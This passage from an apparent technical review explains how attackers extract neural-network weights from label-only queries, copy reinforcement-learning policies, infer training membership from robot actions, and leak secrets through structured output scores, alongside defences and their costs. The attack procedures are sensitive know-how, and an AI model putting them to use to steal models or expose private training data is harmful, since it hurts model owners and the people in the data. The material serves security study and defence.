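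This gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. The next layer's weights can compensate for the factor's size, but its sign matters because it determines on which side of the line the neuron is active. Slope changes don't reveal the sign, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend in the same place by the same amount. They differ only by z, a linear term that other neurons could supply.

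Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. With 64-bit outputs, the 2020 attack recovered a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters (weights and biases) in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. But it had to guess the signs, and every extra neuron in a layer doubled the number of combinations to try. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this guessing with a test based on how fast the outputs change on each side of the switch.

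An attacker who sees only labels can't use any of this. In the example, every reply is "cat", whether the neuron is on or off.

### Following the decision boundary

The label changes only where g = 0. In the example, this decision boundary is the line x₂ = 2 where the neuron is off and x₂ = 2x₁ where it is on. The lines meet at (1, 2), on the neuron's switching line. A bend in the boundary therefore shows where a neuron switches, and the 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues works by finding such bends.

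The attacker starts with two random inputs that get different labels, uses a binary search to find a point on the boundary between them, and then finds a second boundary point nearby. Suppose the two points are (0, 2) and (0.5, 2). The attacker extends the line through them and checks at points along it whether the label still changes from one side of the line to the other. At (1.5, 2) it doesn't, because the boundary has turned upwards, and further searches place the bend at (1, 2). The attacker then measures the boundary's direction on each side of the bend, which takes about one binary search per input feature for each direction.

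One bend isn't enough to identify the neuron, because its switching line could pass through (1, 2) at any angle. Suppose the same neuron also causes a bend at (1.5, 1), in the boundary between cat and a third class. The switching line is then the line through both points, 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. With three features, the decision boundary is a surface that folds along a line, and the neuron's switching plane contains that fold. A single fold lies in many planes, and a second fold determines which one is the neuron's.

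The attacker also has to work out which bends come from the same neuron. With three features, two bends from the same first-layer neuron lie in one plane, while bends from different neurons almost never do. A similar test works with more features. The attacker can then use each group of matching bends to recover one neuron's weights up to scale and sign.

The attacker finds the sign by walking along the boundary away from a bend, once on each side, until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. This usually happens sooner on the side where the target neuron is active, because its changing output adds to the changes that reach later layers. Carlini and colleagues estimated that later neurons change about 1.4 times as fast on that side, and measured a ratio of about 1.2. The result from one bend can be wrong, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many. If the correct side wins 55%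 of the time, about 1,000 walks give 99% confidence.

In deeper layers, each bend reveals only some of a neuron's weights. Neurons in the previous layer that are off at that point output zero, so the weights on their outputs have no effect there. The attacker therefore has to combine bends at which different neurons are on. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* describes the same difficulty for attacks that use raw outputs.

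As with line search on a logistic regression, even a perfect label-only attack can't recover the overall scale of the logits, so the copy's confidence scores can differ from the original's. A single precise score from the original model would correct this.

### From four neurons to 832

The first label-only attack on exact weights, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, worked only on models with two classes. For a network with n neurons in k hidden layers, its computing time grows roughly as

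$$n \times 2^{\,n^2 + n + k}$$

Ignoring constant factors, recovering the weights of a network with four neurons in two layers takes about 17 million steps, and recovering those of a network with ten neurons takes about 5 × 10³⁴. According to Carlini and colleagues, the experiments covered networks with at most four neurons.

The attack by Carlini and colleagues runs in polynomial time, meaning the time it takes grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of exponentially. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Trying every combination of signs for one of its larger layers would have taken 2²⁵⁶ guesses. They recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision and found all 832 signs correctly. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and finding the signs took another 8.5 hours.

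These times don't describe an attack that uses only labels, because the researchers calculated the boundary's direction from the network's own weights to save queries. They also left out the time needed to group the bends, which they thought would take weeks, and assumed when attacking each layer that they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, add that the sign test on this network also had white-box access and detected switches from the neurons' internal states. With only labels, an attacker can mistake small measurement errors for bends, or miss a real bend by taking too long a step. After each bend, the attacker must also measure the boundary's new direction while still very close to the old one.

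Carlini and colleagues later updated their paper with a complete attack that uses only labels, but they demonstrated it on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons whose weights they constructed instead of training. They also adjusted each neuron to be active for about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues point out that this structure makes the signs much easier to find.

### Neurons that almost never switch

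The claim of polynomial time depends on finding bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that this can become exponentially harder with depth. If a neuron is on for a share p of random inputs, the probability that it is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other is 2p(1 − p). For a neuron that is on 99.9999% of the time, this happens for about two in a million pairs. In tests on networks with 20 layers, the number of bends found for a neuron was roughly proportional to this probability, and the neurons that switched least often were exponentially harder to switch in deeper layers.

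Missing the weights of a neuron that is almost always off does little harm to the copy, because the neuron nearly always outputs zero. If the neuron is almost always on, missing its weights introduces errors into the layers that follow.

The paper also offers a partial solution. A neuron that never switches off acts as a linear function, so its weights combine with those of the next layer. The attacker can recover the combination from bends caused by next-layer neurons. The copy then gives the same labels as the original as long as the neuron stays on, though the attacker may never learn where it would switch off.

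Recovering the signs is a second obstacle to a polynomial-time attack. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the boundary-walking method on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. In layers 3 to 7, only about 53% of the votes were correct. An attacker can accept the signs with the highest confidence and try every combination of the rest. But in the last hidden layer, the sign with the 13th-highest confidence was wrong, so the attacker could accept only the top 12 and would have to try about 4.5 million billion combinations of the other 52.

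### A complete attack from labels

The attacks in both 2026 papers find signs more reliably by using the boundary directions that the attacker has already measured. A neuron's weights contribute to the boundary's perpendicular direction only where the neuron is on.

In the two-feature example, the perpendicular direction is (0, 1) where the neuron is off and (−1, 0.5) where it is on. The attacker can calculate the cosine of the angle between each direction and the neuron's weights, (2, 1). The cosine is 0.45 for the first direction and −0.60 for the second. The second is larger in absolute value, which suggests that the neuron is on on that side. Ito and colleagues combine this evidence from many bends and correct for the fact that neurons in a trained network often have similar weights.

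On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, they used 50 bends per neuron to find the signs in layers 2 to 5. Their method got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for boundary walking. Both methods started from error-free measurements. Tang and colleagues recovered all 512 signs of their CIFAR-10 network with a related method, but they also assumed that the earlier layers were known, and they calculated the boundary directions from the weights.

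Ito and colleagues then ran every step using labels alone. Their targets had 784 inputs, 16 neurons in each hidden layer and about 14,000 parameters. They trained two on handwritten digits and two on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
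| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The last column comes from 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, so it doesn't show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures.

Finding and measuring bends took nearly all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. At $0.10 per 1,000 queries, copying a network with four hidden layers would cost about $530,000, and copying one with six more than $10 million. The four-layer network would require nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. The 2020 attack, which used raw outputs, needed only about 90 per parameter for a network with 4,020 parameters in three hidden and output layers. The networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but hiding the raw outputs clearly makes this kind of attack far more expensive.

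### Faster grouping and unknown architectures

The 2024 method groups bends by comparing every pair with a slow calculation on large matrices. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, instead use each bend to estimate the weights of the neuron that causes it, then group the bends whose estimates point in nearly the same or opposite directions. Their method grouped 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method.

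They also tried their method on the CIFAR-10 network from 2024, again using its weights to find the bends. They recovered the first layer up to sign in 6.4 hours, along with 238 of the 256 neurons in the second.

The same paper extends label-only extraction to convolutional networks with max-pooling. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, and max-pooling keeps only the largest result in each small area. Because the positions share weights, the attacker can group bends from different positions. The attack recovered the roughly 2,550 shared weights in the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, in 12.65 hours, using about 2.1 billion queries.

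All these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption for attackers who see raw outputs. The attacker guesses how many neurons a layer has and tries to recover the next layer. If the guess is too high by three, for example, the recovered weights end in three zeros.

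Carlini and colleagues have suggested that attackers who see only labels could count the groups of bends in each layer, since each group should correspond to one neuron. According to Shen and colleagues, nobody had tested this idea in a complete attack on a deep network.

### Large models in use

These attacks are still far from practical against large deployed models. They need a network with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov described ReLU as the only fundamental assumption of their 2020 attack. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* describes an attack that also extends to other piecewise linear functions, but not to smooth ones such as the sigmoid. Many large language models use smooth activation functions, and their attention layers aren't piecewise linear either.

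The label-only attacks also rely on the service accepting any numbers as input and calculating with high precision. A service that takes ordinary image files usually allows only 256 values for each colour of a pixel, so a binary search on one value ends after eight halvings, and the attacks need much finer measurements. Many deployed models also calculate with 16 or fewer bits per number, which can hide small changes near the boundary.

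The networks tested so far are simpler than those that companies would normally use for the same tasks. The CIFAR-10 network from 2024 classified only 52% of test pictures correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that this is normal for a fully connected ReLU network, and that an image transformer had reached 99.5%.

Faster grouping and better sign tests have reduced the computing time, but the number of queries remains a major barrier. Even at 1,000 queries per second, the 106 billion queries needed to recover one of the six-layer networks would take more than three years. Limiting queries is therefore a much stronger defence against weight recovery than against membership inference, which can succeed with a single query.

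## When the output is a number, an action or a vector

The owner of a classifier can hide its scores and still give the user a label. If a regression model's owner hides the confidence or error margin, the user still gets the predicted number. Whether this hinders an attack depends on how much an attacker can learn from that number alone.

### Regression trees

In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues also used their path-finding attack on two regression trees from BigML's public gallery. Shared identifiers had hindered the basic attack on the steak-survey tree, but in the two regression trees every leaf predicted a different number:

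| Tree | Output | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, basic attack | Queries, layered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak Survey | One of five answers | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 4,013 |
| Medical Cover | A number | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 1,788 |
| Bitcoin Price | A number | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 7,390 |

On both regression trees, the basic attack made a copy that agreed with the original on every input tested.

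Since the predicted number identifies the leaf, removing the confidence score would have helped no more than rounding it did. Tramèr and colleagues mentioned that an owner could also round the predictions, but expected this to be worse for users.

In the steak tree, about seven leaves share each identifier. If the Bitcoin tree's 155 predictions were evenly spaced between $100 and $1,000, they would be just under $6 apart. To make seven leaves share each prediction, the service would have to round to steps of roughly $40, and some users would get a price that is $20 off. Even then, the layered attack might succeed, as it did on the steak tree.

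### Linear regression

Equation solving is even simpler for a linear regression than for a logistic one, because the reply is already a weighted sum of the inputs. Take a model that prices a house of a square metres with b bedrooms at

$$2{,}000\,a + 16{,}000\,b + 40{,}000$$

euros. An attacker who doesn't know these three numbers asks about three houses:

| House | Exact reply | Reply rounded to €10,000 |
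|---|---|---|
| 100 m², 2 bedrooms | €272,000 | €270,000 |
| 150 m², 2 bedrooms | €372,000 | €370,000 |
| 100 m², 3 bedrooms | €288,000 | €290,000 |

With exact replies, comparing the first two houses shows that 50 extra square metres add €100,000, or €2,000 per square metre. Comparing the first and third shows that a bedroom adds €16,000, and subtraction then gives the constant of €40,000. Recovering a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, as long as none of them is redundant. The 101 queries needed for 100 features would have cost about five cents at Google's minimum price in 2016.

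With rounded replies, the same calculation puts the value of a bedroom at €20,000, which is 25% too high. But the attacker can get around the rounding with a binary search. Keeping the number of bedrooms at two, they look for the area at which the reply changes from €270,000 to €280,000. The exact price there must be €275,000. The change lies between 100 and 105 square metres, and halving that range nine times locates it at 101.5 to within about 0.01, or about €20 in price. Repeating this for other combinations gives the attacker nearly exact equations with about ten queries each.

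This is Lowd and Meek's line search, except that each change in the reply occurs at a known price, so the attacker also recovers the scale of the weights, which labels would not reveal. An honest buyer, who has no reason to run a binary search, gets estimates that can be €5,000 off.

Adding random noise has a similar problem. If the service draws new noise for each reply, an attacker can average it out over many queries, while a customer who asks once about one house gets the full error. Rounding or adding noise does little harm only where users don't need precision, such as in a delivery estimate given in whole days. A doctor who uses a model to set a warfarin dose needs a precise answer, and the 2014 attack that inferred patients' genetic information used the dose itself.

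### What an agent's actions reveal

The output of a reinforcement-learning policy is an action, and what the owner can hide depends on how the agent chooses it.

A deep Q-network (DQN), a common type of game-playing agent, estimates the future reward of each possible move and makes the move with the highest estimate. These estimates correspond to a classifier's logits. An attacker watching the game sees only the move, which amounts to label-only access, so the owner has nothing left to withhold. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as the usual situation for deployed agents and says it leaves too little information for extraction methods that rely on confidence scores.

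Other agents compute a probability for each action and then choose at random according to those probabilities. The owner can hide the probabilities, but an attacker can estimate them by counting. If the agent chooses an action with probability p, and the attacker sees it choose n times in the same state, the typical error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an action with a probability of 0.7, the estimate is typically off by about 0.005 after 10,000 visits and about 0.05 after 100. Rare actions take longer to measure. An action with a probability of 0.001 appears only about ten times in 10,000 visits, so the estimate is typically off by about a third of its true value.

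MemGuard always gives the same reply to the same query, so attackers can't average out its noise. An owner could similarly make an agent always choose the same action in the same state. That works for a robot that gains nothing from randomness, but in poker an opponent could learn when the agent bluffs.

When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle of −3.2 degrees, the policy is a regression model. The owner can round the angle in a log file, but the car still has to turn by some angle, and rounding that angle makes the steering coarser.

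Counting and binary searches both require the attacker to choose the input. An attacker with a copy of a game or a simulator can return to the same state as often as necessary. Someone watching a delivery robot on the street can't put it back at the same corner with the same pedestrians around it. They see only the states the robot reaches, and a competent robot rarely reaches states where it would make a mistake.

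But the order of the actions also gives the onlooker information that a classifier's user doesn't get. Each action affects the next state, so a sequence can reveal more than the same actions in random order.

### Copying a policy by watching it

Imitation learning means learning a policy from examples of someone else's behaviour. Engineers use it to train robots from human demonstrations, and an attacker can use it to copy another company's agent.

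In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) did this in Cart-Pole, a simple simulation in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. They recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps from agents trained with three different algorithms. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so even the largest set equals only ten full-length episodes. The attacker also saw the rewards and could continue training in a copy of the simulation.

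The aim was to make the original agent fail. In one test, the attacker used the copy to decide when to interfere and which action would do the most harm. With six to eleven interferences per episode, the agent lost at least 477 of its 500 possible points. But Behzadan and Hsu assumed that the attacker could always force the agent to take the chosen action.

Their second test dropped that assumption. They made small changes to the agent's observations that caused the copy to choose a different action, then checked whether the same changes also affected the original. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 500, at which they did:

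| Original agent's algorithm | Copy from 1,000 observations | From 2,500 | From 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO2 | 75 | 113 | 174 |

For DQN, the share of successful changes rose from under 1% to 35%. This attack may therefore need more than two full episodes of play, though ten are enough. However, Cart-Pole is an easy case because its state is only four numbers and it has two actions.

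Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, tried to reproduce the agent's behaviour itself. Their attacker can run the agent in its normal environment and record its states and actions, but does not see the probabilities or know how the owner trained it. The attacker first identifies the training algorithm, which affects how the agent behaves. In the game Pong, for example, when agents were trained with one algorithm, the "up" moves that best revealed it tended to come near the start of a sequence.

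To learn these habits, the researchers trained 50 of their own agents with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 action sequences from each agent. A network trained on sequences of 200 actions identified the right algorithm 82.4% of the time on Cart-Pole, compared with 20% for guessing. It correctly identified 99% of the PPO sequences but only 54% of those from another algorithm, ACER.

The attacker then trains a copy with the identified algorithm, using two networks. One controls the copy, and the other is trained to distinguish the copy's states and actions from the original's. The first network is trained to make them harder to distinguish. On Cart-Pole, a copy of a PPO agent matched the original's reward in the second round of training. When the attacker used PPO to copy an ACER agent, the copy's reward never matched the original's.

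To compare behaviour, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 actions from the original and the copy in each state. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, was below 0.05 in 97% of states. That threshold is loose enough to allow the original to push left 50% of the time and the copy 65%. But an agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm differed from the original much more than the copy did, so the copy had learned the original's particular behaviour as well as the task.

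Chen and colleagues point out that existing ways of changing a model's predictions don't help here, because the attacker uses only the actions and sends only states that an ordinary user might send. Watermarking also failed. A watermark is a secret pattern of behaviour that lets an owner prove a copy is theirs, but the copies earned the same reward as the originals without reproducing the pattern.

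### When the attacker cannot choose the states

*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) considers an attacker who watches a physical system, such as part of a power grid, whose controller takes continuous actions. The attacker can't control how much of the system's behaviour they see. They want a copy whose actions stay within a chosen distance of the original's in every state. Observations alone can't guarantee this, because they don't cover states that have never occurred.

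Sajid and colleagues make up for the missing information with knowledge of what the controller was trained to do. The attacker has an approximate reward function and an approximate model of how the system responds to actions. Training normally ends at a point where small changes to the network's weights no longer improve the reward. Before observing the system, the attacker searches for all such points and treats each as a candidate controller. The attacker then uses observations only to eliminate candidates.

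For example, two candidates may brake equally hard on a dry road but differently on ice. An attacker who watched the car on a single icy morning could rule one of them out. They would then also know how the remaining candidate behaves in conditions they have not observed.

The method comes with a mathematical bound on the copy's error, but the search takes a lot of computation. It starts from a grid of possible weight settings, and with ten values per weight, a network with only 20 weights would have 10²⁰ grid points. The result matters more as a warning about what to keep secret, because an attacker can learn much more from a small number of observed actions if the company has published its reward function and simulator.

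An attacker can also use a policy to infer the conditions in which the owner trained it. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) describes two ways to do this when the attacker can only query the policy. One searches for the dynamics of the training environment. The other starts with a list of possible robot configurations, trains a policy for each, and uses those policies' performance to infer which configuration the target policy was trained for.

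### Recognising training data from movements

Label-only membership attacks check whether a model gives the right answer, or how much an input must change before the answer changes. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) point out that reinforcement learning generally has no labels. The agent learns from rewards rather than from a recorded correct action for each state.

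The attack compares whole sequences of actions. Its targets were agents that had learned from recorded trajectories to make three simulated bodies hop, run or walk. At every step, an agent outputs between three and eight continuous numbers, which drive the joints. The attacker trains shadow agents on similar recordings, then pairs recordings with movements that the agents produced from the same starting position. A classifier learns to recognise which recordings and movements belong to the same agent. It receives only the actions, not the states or rewards.

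The attack was over 84% accurate at deciding whether a single trajectory was in the training data, and over 97% accurate for a batch of trajectories. But for the hopping body, batches of five or fewer gave worse results than single trajectories, perhaps because the researchers used a different kind of network for batches. Longer trajectories were easier to recognise.

Gomrokchi and colleagues tested how much the order of the actions mattered by training the attack on sequences of actions drawn at random from the recordings. The attack's accuracy fell significantly, even though the target agents shuffle their training data before learning from it. Shuffling had therefore not removed the traces of the original order.

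A newer study, *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports how well such attacks work at low false-positive rates. It tested them on models that take a camera image and an instruction and return a robot's next movement. These models learn to reproduce the actions of people demonstrating a task, and the recordings can show the inside of a home or the care of a patient.

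With these models, unlike the simulated bodies, the attacker has a recorded action to compare with the output. In this regression version of the gap attack, the attacker gives the model an image and instruction from a demonstration and measures how far the model's action is from the demonstrator's. A small distance suggests that the model trained on that moment.

Many of these models build an action from discrete units, and compute a probability for each unit, so the researchers could test whether an owner gains anything by hiding the probabilities. The table shows averages over four sets of simulated tasks:

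| Model | What the attacker uses | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Probabilities of the recorded action | 0.81 | 16% | 5% |
| OpenVLA | The model's action only | 0.92 | 70% | 58% |
| π₀-fast | Probabilities of the recorded action | 1.00 | 99.8% | 95% |
| π₀-fast | The model's action only | 0.97 | 73% | 29% |

Hiding the probabilities would not protect OpenVLA, because an attack that uses only the action works better than one that uses the probabilities. It would help protect π₀-fast, but the attacker would still identify almost three-quarters of the training-set members at a 1% false-positive rate. The action is already rounded in a sense, because the model builds it from a limited set of units, but the attack still worked.

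An attacker who has a whole demonstration doesn't need the recorded actions. They give the model the images in order and measure how smoothly its actions follow one another. The score is minus the average size of the change from one action to the next, so smoother movement scores higher. For a joint with settings of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the average change is 0.1, so the score is −0.1. For settings of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.1, it is −0.35. Models tend to produce smoother actions on demonstrations they were trained on, and on OpenVLA this score had an AUC of 0.9989.

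Developers often train such models many times over on a small set of demonstrations, which encourages memorisation and so helps an attacker. But the attacker also needs to feed recorded images into the model, which someone who only watches the robot can't do. A customer who buys the robot or has access to its software might be able to.

### Changing the actions

If an attacker sees only the agent's actions, an output transformation has to change what the agent does. Chen and colleagues suggest making agents more random, but acknowledge that this could make them less useful. Behzadan and Hsu propose limiting the loss of usefulness by having the agent choose at random only among actions whose expected reward is close to the highest. If the expected reward is 9.8 for pushing left, 9.7 for pushing right and 4.0 for standing still, the agent would choose randomly between left and right.

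They did not test this, and it has a basic weakness. If the agent's choice depends only on the current state and chance, an attacker with enough observations can learn how likely the agent is to choose each action in each state. A copy that uses the same probabilities will earn the same average reward as the agent. The randomness slows copying and hides which of the good actions is best, but an attacker who wants a working agent may not need to know which is best.

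In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) make imitation harder by training several policies and picking one at random at the start of each episode. The observer doesn't know which one is acting. Suppose one policy always passes an obstacle on the left and another always passes it on the right. Both reach the other side, but a copy trained on a mixture of their moves chooses left or right afresh at every step and can end up going back and forth in front of the obstacle.

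The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward of the experts}] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward of the copy}]$$

where β sets how much reward the owner will give up to harm the copy. During training, the researchers simulate the copy by picking an expert again at each step.

Two protected experts were tested on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches one corner. The best possible policy scored −9 on average, the experts −15.27, and a copy trained on a million steps −45.18. The experts therefore took about 70% longer than necessary, and the copy took about three times as long as the experts. In places right beside the goal, an expert would stand still, which hurts the copy but can also waste the whole episode for an agent that starts there. A delivery company that protected its robots this way would pay for the detours every day, even if nobody was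 trying to copy the robots.

The defence also assumes that the copy bases each action on the current state alone. A copy that also uses earlier moves could infer that the agent has been keeping left, and keep left too. This is a serious limitation, because attackers already use sequences of actions to identify training algorithms and training data. Zhan and colleagues say their method can be extended to copies that use earlier moves.

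### Vectors, maps, clusters and alarms

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, with similar items getting similar lists. A search service can withhold its embeddings and return only the matching documents, but a company that sells embeddings has to return them. A list of 768 numbers at 32 bits each holds up to 24,576 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a ten-class label. Keeping only the sign of each number cuts this to 768 bits and still allows rough comparisons. But the comparisons that make embeddings useful also help an attacker, who can embed guesses about a secret text and see which comes closest to that text's embedding.

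A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. If the owner hides the scores and returns only the classes, a 512 × 512 picture with 20 possible classes still yields 262,144 labels, or up to 1.1 million bits. The labels actually carry far less information, because neighbouring pixels usually have the same class. But one reply still shows the outline of every object, and an attacker can see how each outline shifts when the input changes slightly. Returning a coarser map would reveal less, but it would also be less useful to a surgeon or driver who needs the exact edge.

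Clustering sorts records into groups. In the common k-means method, each group has a centre, and a record joins the group whose centre is nearest. The distance to that centre is the equivalent of a confidence score. In d dimensions, an attacker can calculate a centre's position from its exact distances to d + 1 well-chosen points, just as three distances locate a point on a map. If the service returns only the group, the attacker can still search for the boundary, which lies halfway between two centres. If a company clusters its existing customers once and accepts no new records, an attacker can't make any of these queries.

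An anomaly detector gives each event a score for how unusual it is and raises an alarm above a threshold. An intruder who sees the scores can adjust an attack step by step until it looks normal. The owner can hide the scores from whoever caused the event and show them to the security team, which needs them to decide what to investigate first. The intruder may still be able to tell whether there was an alarm, for instance because the system blocked them, and can use that as a label.

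### TUPLE-Bench: fields that say more than the answer

Some recent services take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a structured reply for other software to act on. The reply contains the chosen answer, a score for every option and sometimes a separate confidence field. In *TUPLE-Bench*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured what each field reveals and how useful it is to the recipient.

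In one of their scenarios, a dispatcher may know that a parcel is late but not why. The model reads an internal report that gives the cause, such as a missed transfer or a backlog at the sorting centre. Yang and colleagues wrote 720 pairs of cases with AI help, covering deliveries, equipment repairs and computer faults. The two cases in a pair differ only in the secret cause and the report that describes it.

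They first gave nine models a list of 16 causes plus the option "withhold", and told them to withhold any cause the recipient was not allowed to know. A model might give "withhold" a score of 0.90, a missed transfer 0.07 and a sorting backlog 0.01. This reply follows the instruction, but its second-highest score reveals that the cause was a missed transfer. The model Sage chose "withhold" in 98.96% of cases, and in 98.25% of those the highest remaining score belonged to the true cause. Across the nine models, 91.88% to 99.93% of replies revealed the cause, either directly or through the scores.

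To improve the defence, the second test removed the causes from the list and offered only four broad categories, such as "delay" and "damage". The attacker knew the right category and had to choose between two possible causes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 51% to 58% of the time from the chosen category alone, and 63% to 75% of the time with all the fields. The scores for "delay" and "damage" apparently vary with the cause of a delay, even though no score refers to the cause.

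The full reply also helped the recipient. Yang and colleagues simulated three tasks in which the dispatcher could act immediately or, in some cases, pay for a review or an extra check. A wrong route cost 10 units, a review 2 and a check 0.4. In all 27 combinations of model and task, the full reply lowered costs by 10% to 76% compared with the category alone.

The separate confidence field was a worse trade-off. Adding it to the category raised the attacker's average accuracy for every model, by 2 to 10 percentage points, but did not reliably lower costs. For Sage, it raised the cost of one task from 0.111 to 0.147. An owner who wants to withhold some of the output could start with this field.

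Yang and colleagues also propose workflow-constrained privacy quantization, a finer method that changes the scores only when this doesn't affect what the recipient does. Suppose a dispatcher sends every case with a top score below 0.8 to a reviewer. Scores of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.97 all lead to automatic handling, so the service can return 0.9 for each. The researchers required the replacement to lead to the same action as the original scores in 18 specified workflows. If no replacement did, the service returned the original scores.

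The next table gives the percentage of causes that the attacker identified from three models' replies, after retraining the attack on each defence:

| Defence | TypeSafe | OpenJev | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 62.2 | 76.4 |
| Rounding to steps of 0.1 | 66.3 | 59.0 | 67.4 |
| Random noise | 61.7 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| Workflow-constrained replacement | 58.7 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

The replacement protected the causes best and left every cost unchanged. This works because the owner knows in advance how recipients use the scores. A new customer who sends cases scoring below 0.85 to review would get 0.9 for a case that really scored 0.83, and would wrongly handle it automatically. The method is a practical alternative to hiding the scores for a service with a few known recipients, but not for a public service, which can't list its users' workflows.

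The cases and costs are artificial, and a real attacker would rarely know that the cause is one of two possibilities. But the attacker here had only one reply per case and could not send follow-up questions.

The same question of what the recipient needs to act on applies to every type of output:

| Output | What the owner can withhold | What the attacker keeps | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
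| Number from a regression model | The error margin, or some of the digits | The number, which can identify a tree's leaf or supply an equation | No warning of unreliable predictions, or less accurate ones |
| Discrete action, always the same in a given state | The estimated value of each action | The action | Little, except for operators who want to see close decisions |
| Discrete action, chosen at random | The probabilities | The frequency of each action in repeated states | Little, unless the owner also removes the randomness and the agent becomes predictable |
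| Continuous action | Some of the precision | The movement | Coarser control |
| Embedding | Some of the digits, or the whole vector if the service does the search | Approximate distances, or the search results | Poorer matches, or no way to use the vector elsewhere |
| Segmentation map | The scores for each pixel, or fine detail | A class for each pixel or block | No warning of uncertain areas, or blurred edges |
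| Cluster assignment | The distance to each centre | The group, and so the boundaries between groups | No way to spot borderline records |
| Anomaly score | The score | Whether there was an alarm | No ranking of alarms |
| Structured decision | The scores and the confidence field, or differences that don't affect known workflows | The chosen category and a weak hint of the cause | More wrong or unnecessary actions, or scores that suit only known workflows |

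## The 2023 practitioner survey and the question it dropped

Researchers have tested many attacks on models with restricted outputs, but it is much less clear how many model owners restrict outputs. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask about this in their 2023 survey of AI practitioners. They dropped the question after a pilot because it didn't suit everyone they wanted to survey.

### How the survey worked

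Grosse and colleagues wanted to check whether the assumptions behind common attacks hold in practice. A paper on model stealing may assume that an attacker can send 10,000 queries, but outsiders rarely know whether a company would allow that many. The survey covered evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference, which uses a model's weights to learn about its training data. It also covered poisoning and backdoors, which both involve tampering with the training data. Poisoning makes the model less accurate, and a backdoor makes it give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret pattern.

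The researchers recruited participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through LinkedIn, Twitter, personal contacts and Slack groups for AI practitioners. Participants had to be working with AI at the time, and the researchers turned away people who said they only used tools such as ChatGPT. Nobody was paid. Of the 271 people who took part, 201 answered every question. Just over half had models in production, and about three-quarters worked for companies based in North America or Europe.

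The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, mostly multiple choice. Participants who worked on several projects had to pick one and answer about that.

Before the launch, ten people from the researchers' networks tried out the questionnaire. All had worked with AI in industry, some with reinforcement learning. They thought aloud as they filled it in so the team could spot misunderstandings. The first six testers understood all but three questions well. The team rewrote those three and tried them on the other four.

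### The dropped question

Grosse and colleagues explain the omission in their section on limitations. They had planned to ask about output transformations "like not providing confidence scores", but pretests showed that this was too specific for a sample that included "RL [reinforcement learning] or DM [data mining] with non-discrete outputs", so they left the subject for future work. Elsewhere they say that their definitions cover both confidence scores and single top answers, and that they left out such details to include different kinds of AI.

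The paper doesn't print the planned question, and it doesn't report what the testers said about it or whether it was one of the three questions that caused trouble.

The explanation is plausible, but the difficulty depends on the type of output rather than the field. Some reinforcement-learning agents compute probabilities that their owners could hide, while many ordinary regression models have no confidence scores.

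Suppose the question had been "Do you hide confidence scores?" All of these owners could honestly answer no:

| System | Reason for answering no |
|---|---|
| Photo classifier that returns all ten scores | The owner shows the scores |
| House-price model that returns only a price | The model has no scores |
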